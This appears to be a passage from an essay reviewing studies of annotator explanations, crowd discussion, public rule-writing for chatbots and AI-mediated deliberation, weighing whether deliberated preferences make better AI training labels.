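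Explaining a judgment takes much longer than making it. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 professional annotators make 4,200 judgments about which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. Each judgment took just under a minute on average. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their thinking aloud, which added an average of 4.6 minutes per judgment for helpfulness and 5.1 for harmlessness. A developer could therefore collect about six judgments without explanations in the time needed for one with an explanation.

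To help AI models predict how each annotator would judge new pairs, He and colleagues gave them the explanations. With only examples of an annotator's past judgments, the models were right 50.1% of the time on helpfulness and 48.9% on harmlessness. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would score 33%. Adding the explanations raised accuracy to 53.7% and 50.5%. But across all the versions they tried, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing each annotator's most common answer.

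The annotators explained their choices after making them, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking aloud changes a preference. The experiment also treats the one-minute judgment as the correct answer, so a model that predicted what the annotator would want on reflection would lose points. He and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations may be rationalizations. Explaining before choosing might well change the choice, as it did in the experiments with jams and posters.

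### Reading a stranger's argument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) split an argument into small tasks. Crowd workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. Official guidelines determine the correct answer, but they are easy to misapply. For example, a national official counts as having lived in the country, but working in a place isn't enough to count as having lived there. A worker answered, wrote a justification, read someone else's argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their answer.

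In a study by Drapeau and colleagues, 51 workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, while 116 who went through every step were right 71% of the time. Workers who had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time before reading any opposing argument, which accounts for more than half of the difference. Having to give reasons may have made them more careful, but the researchers can't rule out that the longer task kept a different set of workers.

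In another experiment, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading other workers' arguments and 46% of the time after reading the researchers' arguments. About the same share of changes were corrections in both cases. In an early prototype, bad arguments had persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments had persuaded to abandon a wrong one.

To limit this, Drapeau and colleagues selected workers whose justifications scored high on a formula for reading difficulty. With these workers, the complete procedure reached 84% accuracy. Combining independent answers never exceeded 65%, however many workers took part, because most of them made the same mistakes. Workers took a median of 25 minutes to label twenty sentences with arguments and 15 minutes without.

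A flaw in the experiment is that the correct answer to all 20 questions was yes, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would also have raised their accuracy. Selecting workers by how they write is also harder to defend when collecting preferences, because it excludes the preferences of people who write plainly.

### Talking it through

For *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) replaced the prewritten arguments with a live chat between two workers who had given different answers. On 23 questions, mostly from *MicroTalk*, discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading a single argument. In a word game with seven to ten possible answers, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The word game result is more convincing because workers could not have done well by answering yes more often.

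A chat lets people respond to the particular mistake their partner is making. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why workers had changed their answers. In the sentence task, an argument had convinced them in 79% of cases, and in another 18% they had learned something about the rules. In the word game, 28% of changes came from agreeing on what something in the question meant. The transcripts suggest that workers changed their answers mostly because of the reasons their partners gave, though social pressure would be hard to see in a transcript.

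Each discussion in the sentence task took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument, partly because workers had to wait for each other. At that rate, discussing all 1.4 million of Llama 2's comparisons would take about 89,000 hours. Chen and colleagues think argument is probably unnecessary for ordinary training labels, where a larger amount of noisy data may be a better use of resources. They would keep it for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

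It is also unclear how far these gains carry over to preferences. Workers in the sentence task did better by applying someone else's guidelines more accurately, and in 70% of discussions they cited the rules by the short names the researchers had given them. To use Coyne's distinction, this is useful evidence if annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgment, but weak evidence about tasks meant to record the annotators' own preferences.

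Schaekermann and colleagues came closer to that situation by including a subjective task. Their 316 workers either judged sentences like those in *MicroTalk* or decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. The researchers formed groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each member privately chose one of the two original answers or marked the case "irresolvable".

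The researchers knew the correct answers only in the sentence task. In that task, workers who had discussed a case did significantly better than they had at first and better than the two small groups who reconsidered without discussion. The comparison excluded anyone who chose "irresolvable", which may have inflated the result if those people would otherwise have been wrong.

Groups were less likely to agree when members described a case as subjective, poorly defined or contradictory. But groups discussing sarcasm were no less likely to agree overall than groups discussing the sentences. People can evidently reach a shared answer through discussion even when no definition settles the question, so agreement is weak evidence that a right answer existed.

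### Groups that write the rules

Some researchers have asked groups to discuss what an AI system should do in general, rather than to discuss individual labels. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did this in *STELA* with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Latino people and Southeast Asians. Participants joined one of eight moderated 90-minute discussions. Each covered a few chatbot conversations that the researchers chose because they fell between harmless and offensive.

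The researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules and compared them with published rules for the chatbots Claude (Anthropic), Sparrow (DeepMind) and Llama 2 (Meta). For some of the categories they used, the table shows the share of each set that fell into each one. A rule could belong to more than one category.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
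| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The study had no group that wrote rules without discussing them, so this may not be an effect of discussion. The participants also differed from the developers, and the conversations made some topics more likely to come up. Nobody raised existential risk, for instance, but they were talking about offensive speech towards their own communities. Participants rated every conversation before and after discussing it, which could have shown how discussion changed their minds, but the paper's results concern the rules.

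The discussions produced reasons that a rating leaves out. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry meant they no longer counted as underprivileged and couldn't get a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and sent the user to someone who could. A score of 2 out of 7 would have shown that the participant disliked the response, but not what they wanted instead. Some of these reasons might have emerged without a discussion, though, because participants had also explained their first ratings in writing.

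A larger project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), asked 1,002 American adults for principles that a chatbot should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis, a website on which people vote on each other's statements and add their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, which left 275 statements, and scored each by multiplying its support in two groups of people who tended to vote alike:

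score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2. A statement with 95% support in group 1 and 45% in group 2 has 78% support overall, more than a statement with 75% support in both. But the first statement scores only 0.43, while the second scores 0.56. The cutoff for inclusion was about 0.72. Neither probability can exceed 1, so every statement that passed had at least about 72% estimated support in each group.

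*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring answers part of this objection, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group can still lose every vote.

About half of the concepts in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which set of principles they used. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. Human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were. The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its principles.

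Participants in this project voted without exchanging reasons, yet impartiality stood out as it did in the DeepMind discussions. Discussion is therefore less likely to have produced the emphasis on impartiality in *STELA*. A simpler explanation is that members of the public care more about impartiality than developers do, or think of it sooner.

### An AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system that mediates between people who disagree about social and political questions. Participants write their opinions, an AI model drafts a statement that the group might accept, and the model revises it using their criticisms. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to ones by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased.

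Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but found no such change when people only shared their opinions with each other. Similarly, the 26 workers in Schaekermann and colleagues' study didn't detectably improve after seeing how others had answered. Knowing that people disagree seems to have less effect than engaging with what they think.

However, a less divided group hasn't necessarily reached a better view. People may have moved towards the AI's statement because it was well written, just as *MicroTalk*'s workers were persuaded more often by the researchers' arguments. The model also selects and words the objections, so its makers could influence the groups' conclusions. Written mediation does make it harder for a loud participant to take over, though.

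None of the questions was about AI replies, and adapting the method to labeling would take further work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that little empirical research exists on how well language models support deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. A developer who wants the public to accept the result should probably care about relationships between annotators, though one who only wants better labels may not.

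### Whether the later preference is better

The crowd experiments could show improvement because their questions had known answers. The studies of values had no such answers to check against, so they could show only that people's views moved closer together or that the public's rules differed from developers'. To call a deliberated preference better, a developer needs an argument about how people reached it.

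The case for discussion is easy to make in the tenant example. An annotator who switches to reply A after hearing about termination clauses has learned something relevant to what they wanted all along, and such learning is a large part of what makes a preference considered. Discussion leaves a record of reasons, so someone else can check whether the clause exists. Bergman and colleagues also expect that hearing other perspectives helps people understand their own preferences.

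But the annotator might also have switched because two others disagreed with them. Schaekermann and colleagues looked for this in groups that began with a two-to-one split. In about half of these groups, everyone ended up accepting the original majority's answer. The researchers conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink. That conclusion is too strong, because the other half includes groups that stayed divided as well as groups that the dissenter won over, so the figures don't show that a good argument from one person could beat a majority. The researchers had also offered workers a bonus when everyone in the group chose the correct answer, which gave dissenters a financial reason to give in.

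The effect of dominant speakers is harder to assess. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another, and that their agreed answers were more likely to be correct. In a task with rules, the person who writes the most may be the one who understood the rules. On a question of taste, the same pattern would mean that one person's taste had counted for more than the others'.

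Deliberation also changes who takes part. In the same study, 13% of workers left after judging the items alone, and 78% completed all four stages. The stages were spread over several hours and paid about $6 for an hour's work. Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. The people who remain may have more free time, more patience or more interest in AI than the average user, and they may want different things from AI.

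Finally, a preference formed in a long discussion can differ greatly from what people want in ordinary use. Participants in *STELA* asked for more context, sources and acknowledgment of nuance, which is understandable after 90 minutes on a few difficult conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question on the bus may find the same additions tiresome. How much this matters depends on the request. The tenant would probably be grateful for a warning she hadn't thought to ask for, but a joke has failed if people find it funny only after discussing it.

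Researchers could separate some of these explanations with a better experiment on AI replies. They could give one group of annotators time to reflect alone, a second the same time plus the facts that came up in discussion, and a third a discussion. If the second and third groups give the same labels, information explains the change. If only the third group changes its answers, the cause could be persuasion or pressure. *MicroTalk* gives some reason to expect a difference between the second and third groups, because in early trials workers who saw arguments for both sides before answering did no better than usual.

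Having several groups discuss the same pair would also help. Groups that respond to reasons should tend to reach the same answer, while groups that follow a majority or a dominant speaker should agree internally but differ from one another. This is feasible, since Schaekermann and colleagues collected up to 16 separate discussions of each of their most ambiguous cases. The researchers could then ask each person again, alone, a week later. A change that lasts is more likely to reflect what the person thinks, though it can still be a mistake. When advice has a visible outcome, the researchers could check which label people endorse in hindsight, as Liang and colleagues did with shoppers.

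Until someone runs such tests, discussion is easier to justify for writing rules than for producing individual labels. *STELA* paid its participants $6,600 in total, and a developer could apply the resulting rules to any number of replies. But applying them still takes judgment. Under one rule, the chatbot should give several perspectives on political issues while noting when one side has a much stronger factual basis. An annotator with a minute per comparison would have to decide what counts as "much stronger" without having heard the discussion that produced the rule.
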